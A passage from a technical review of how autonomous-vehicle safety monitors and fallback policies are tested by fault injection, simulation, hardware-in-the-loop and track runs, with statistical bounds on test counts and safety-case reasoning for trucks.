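In one example, a car cut in front of the vehicle at 33.5 m/s (about 120 km/h), which reduced $\delta$ from 20 m to 2 m. The injector then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and braking could no longer prevent a crash. If the fault had occurred a few seconds earlier, the vehicle would have had room to recover.

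The contrast with random injection is somewhat exaggerated. If Jha and colleagues had drawn their 5,000 random faults from the same list, they would have found about 23 of the 460 hazards on average. They found none, so the random faults must have been mostly milder. The search also depends on its model, which leaves out skidding and slopes, so it could miss a fault that is dangerous only on ice.

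### From choosing faults to writing tests

Since 2019, researchers have extended guided testing to traffic scenes and high-level commands. *DriveFuzz* (2022) mutates driving scenes and uses a driving-quality score to guide the search towards dangerous behaviour. It found 33 new bugs, 30 of them in two driving systems. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injects wrong mission commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or crossing a restricted area, close to the point where the vehicle must decide. It measures false rejections as well as missed faults.

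Other tools use language models to write the tests. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes one that generates fault tests from written safety requirements and runs them on real hardware. The generated tests had an F1-score, which combines precision and completeness, of 97.5%.

*FaultGene* rewrites an existing driving scene to include the effects of a fault. Its developers trained it on 600 combinations of scene and fault and tested it on 200 others. For a driving system with separate perception, planning and control, about 89% of the programs it generated compiled and ran, compared with 55% for a language model without this training. The developers estimate that it cuts the time needed to prepare such tests by a factor of 72.

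They also measured how often the vehicle completed its task when the camera lost some frames. The last column comes from the generated tests, and the others come from tests that engineers prepared by hand for real computers.

| Task | 1% of frames lost | 10% lost | 10% lost, generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Taking a sharp bend | 100% | 88.8% | 86.2% |
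| Overtaking | 97.1% | 54.6% | 62.3% |

Losing a tenth of the camera frames hardly affects following but makes overtaking fail almost half the time, so a safety policy should forbid overtaking well before the camera fails completely. The generated tests show the same pattern but make overtaking look safer than it was, so engineers should check any numerical limit on the real computers.

### Simulated roads and real computers

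AD-EYE, KTH's simulation platform, lets engineers test an architecture before building a vehicle. Mohan and Törngren required it to run several channels at once, inject faults while the simulation runs, and script those faults with the same tools used to script the traffic scenes. Commercial software simulates the road and sensors, and the open-source driving system Autoware serves as the nominal channel. Engineers could add dead pixels or noise to a camera image, or alter data inside a channel. They can then repeat a scene automatically with different starting positions, sensor mountings and lighting.

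The scenes are independent of the driving software, so engineers can give two architectures the same test. This helps answer early questions, such as how many lidars a truck needs to complement its existing cameras. Mohan and Törngren used the platform to refine some safety requirements and check the field of view certain sensors needed, but the platform was not mature enough to work through them all. They demonstrated that the safety channel could step in and start a safe stop, but reported no detection times or failure rates. Svahn adds that ARCHER's researchers used the simulation environment to test several monitoring architectures in different situations.

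AD-EYE's channels exchange messages through the Robot Operating System (ROS), which made it easy to reuse existing code but cannot reproduce how a vehicle's computers schedule urgent tasks. A switch between channels that takes 50 ms in the simulation might therefore take 300 ms on a busy computer in the truck.

Engineers can measure such delays with hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the vehicle's actual computers receive data from a simulated road and send their commands back to it. *A Distributed Safety Mechanism using Middleware and Hypervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Bijlsma, Buriachevskyi and colleagues, 2020) describes the forerunner of Fu and colleagues' design. In it, hypervisors divide each computer into the isolated compartments described earlier, and middleware carries messages between programs. Fu and colleagues report that this mechanism ran on a hardware-in-the-loop setup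 with a driving simulator.

Tests on real computers can reveal late messages and overloaded processors, which Fu and colleagues' model leaves out. But testing the earlier mechanism doesn't show that a vehicle's software matches the model they later proved correct. To check that, engineers would need a comparison like the one Krook and colleagues proposed, with the same sequences of faults injected into the software and the model.

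### An obstacle that the main software misses

Bansal and colleagues tested whether their safety layer, the simple lidar program introduced earlier, stops a vehicle when its neural networks miss an obstacle. In simulation, a vehicle approached a stationary one in its lane at eight speeds from 5 to 40 m/s, starting from ten distances between 10 and 100 m. They ran each combination ten times in three configurations, 2,400 runs in all:

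- The main driving software worked alone.
- The brakes came on at once, which gave the best stop physically possible.
- The whole system ran, but the injector deleted the obstacle from the neural networks' output.

Immediate braking is a useful comparison because a vehicle that starts too close to the obstacle will hit it whatever the safety layer does.

Bansal and colleagues had calculated that the safety layer could guarantee a stop from speeds up to 17.71 m/s (about 64 km/h). Below that speed, the runs with the injected fault had the same outcomes as immediate braking, but above it they ended in more collisions.

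The calculation assumed a computing delay of 10 ms, but the slowest measured times were 38 ms for detecting obstacles and 10 ms for responding. Using the total of 48 ms lowers the limit only to about 17.4 m/s. For a truck that brakes at 4 m/s² after half a second, the limit would be about 40 km/h.

Bansal and colleagues also tested the lidar program on recordings of 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's vehicles. An automatic check confirmed that the program had detected 7,402 of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels in the data and ten to a vehicle that the program had split into two boxes, and concluded that the program had missed none of the obstacles.

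### A race car and a car park

Tests on real vehicles include unplanned faults. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes the safety software of a driverless race car that competed in the Indy Autonomous Challenge, where cars can reach about 280 km/h. Its policy normally stops the car gradually, because locking the brakes at high speed could make it spin. If the program that controls the brakes has crashed, a monitor sends its own braking command. If the link to the actuators has also failed, someone must shut off the engine remotely.

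Harder and colleagues present three recordings from the track:

- The car's combined position estimate, updated 100 times a second, became unreliable. The software switched to satellite positions, which were accurate but arrived only 20 times a second.
- The program that selects the best position crashed. After 500 ms without a heartbeat, a monitor took over its job. When the positioning program crashed too, the monitor ordered a gradual stop.
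- While overtaking, the car sometimes lost track of its opponent or wrongly placed it a safe distance behind. The software waited for several consistent measurements before moving back across.

The 500 ms wait would be long for a truck on a motorway. Harder and colleagues also allow 500 ms without satellite positions, because at 40 m/s the car travels 20 m in that time, the longest distance they considered safe. At its top speed, the car would travel 39 m. A policy could avoid this problem by setting the limit in metres and calculating the time from the current speed.

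The team had too little track time for rigorous testing, and the design assumes that the monitors themselves work. The recordings show that each response can succeed, but not how often it would.

Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors of their Connected Dependability Cage on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. The function monitor, described earlier, compares two neural networks. The anomaly monitor checks for scenes unlike those in the network's training data. When a person lay in the car's path, the anomaly monitor triggered an emergency stop and the system recorded the scene. After the researchers retrained the network on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

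Retraining removed the alarm, but the published result doesn't show that the vehicle would stop for the person, which it must still do. The second run also used much the same scene as the training data, so it doesn't show that the network would recognise someone lying in the road at night. Aslam and colleagues evaluated each monitor separately. Their design calls for switching to a simpler perception system, but they haven't yet tested the switch. They plan to take measurements on public roads.

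### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose engineers run $n$ independent tests and the policy never fails. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 runs without a failure, engineers can claim a failure rate of at most one in a thousand, compared with one in a hundred after 300 such runs.

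A failure rate of one in a thousand can still be useful, because the policy acts only after a fault. If the main channel fails once in 100,000 hours and the response fails at most once in a thousand faults, the truck loses control at most $10^{-5} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-8}$ times per hour, which equals the ASIL D target. Demonstrating the same rate by ordinary driving would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 24 billion km at 80 km/h. Aslam and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.62 billion km for validating motorway driving.

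The runs must be independent and represent the conditions the truck will meet. Bansal and colleagues recorded no misses among 7,565 obstacles, which would suggest a miss rate below 0.04% if the obstacles were independent, but many were the same vehicles in successive frames. If we treat only the 16 scenes as independent, the upper bound on the share of scenes with a miss is 17%. If only 30 of 3,000 runs without a failure take place in tunnels, the upper bound on the failure rate in tunnels is about one in ten.

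Results from guided search can't be used to estimate the failure rate. Jha and colleagues found 460 hazards in 561 tests, but their search chose the worst faults, so the result doesn't mean that 82% of all faults are dangerous. A sensible programme uses guided search to find and correct weaknesses, then draws a fresh random sample for the estimate. If a run in that sample fails and engineers change the policy, they need another sample, because the old runs tested a different policy.

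### Where simulation differs from the road

Three thousand simulated runs without a safety violation are evidence of how the policy performs in the simulator. To apply that result to the road, engineers also need evidence that the simulator matches real driving in the ways that affect safety.

Simulated sensors may be unrealistically good, like the perfect ones that AD-EYE's safety channel had. Injected faults may also be simpler than real ones. An engineer can cut off a radar's data at a precise moment, whereas a corroded connector may fail for half a second, recover, and fail again when the truck hits a pothole. A monitor that detects every lasting loss of data could miss many of these brief interruptions.

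Simulated drivers also usually follow a script, but if the truck brakes hard after a fault, a real driver behind it may be looking at a phone. Simulators have bugs too. *DriveFuzz* found three in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator that *FaultGene* also uses.

Engineers can check a simulator by repeating some of its scenes on a test track with the same fault. The comparison should include scenes close to the limit, where a small error changes the outcome. If the simulated truck stops 2 m short of an obstacle but the real truck needs 3 m more than the simulated one to stop, the simulated run was a false pass.

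### Building the safety case

A safety case is the manufacturer's structured argument that the truck is safe enough. It divides a broad claim, such as "the truck is safe after a radar failure", into smaller claims that engineers can support separately.

| Claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The radar seldom fails | Supplier tests and field records | Rougher roads than in the tests |
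| Monitors detect the failure | Faults injected into real hardware | A kind of failure that nobody injected |
| The policy always chooses a mode that working parts can carry out | Model checking | Software that differs from the model |
| The switch finishes in time | Hardware-in-the-loop tests | Busier computers on the road |
| The stop is safe in traffic | Simulation and track tests | Drivers who behave differently from those in the tests |

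The claims also have to hold together as numbers. If $\lambda$ is the rate of dangerous failures, $DC$ the diagnostic coverage and $p$ the chance that the response to a detected failure goes wrong, the rate at which the truck loses control is about

$$\lambda\,\big[(1 - DC) + DC \times p\big]$$

With a fault rate of $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ per hour, 99.9% detection coverage and a one in a thousand chance $p$ that the policy fails after a detected fault, the combined failure rate is $2 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour. This is twice the ASIL D target, even though the evidence for detection and for the response each looked sufficient on its own. Engineers can avoid counting missed detections separately by injecting the fault into the hardware and testing the whole chain from monitor to stop. If the simulation instead passes the fault directly to the policy, 3,000 clean runs test only the response.

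ISO 26262 requires a safety case for functional safety. ISO/TS 5083, which ISO published in 2025 to replace ISO/TR 4804, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating level 3 and level 4 systems as a whole. The US standard UL 4600 centers on the safety case but doesn't prescribe pass marks for road tests. The manufacturer therefore has to justify the number of test runs and explain why they represent the truck's ODD.

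The safety argument is weakest for learned perception. Aslam and colleagues point out that engineers can require a network to detect pedestrians but cannot specify what this means for every pattern of pixels. They add that the industry has no standard procedure for arguing that such a network is safe. A monitor can support the argument, but engineers then also need evidence for the monitor.

Once trucks are in service, engineers can check their assumptions against field records. If radars fail five times as often as expected, the response has to be five times as reliable to meet the same target, and engineers need about 15,000 clean runs instead of 3,000. Records of needless stops show whether the alarm thresholds are too strict. But a fault that the monitors miss may leave no record unless it causes a crash, so operators should also compare the faults mechanics find with those the truck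 reported.
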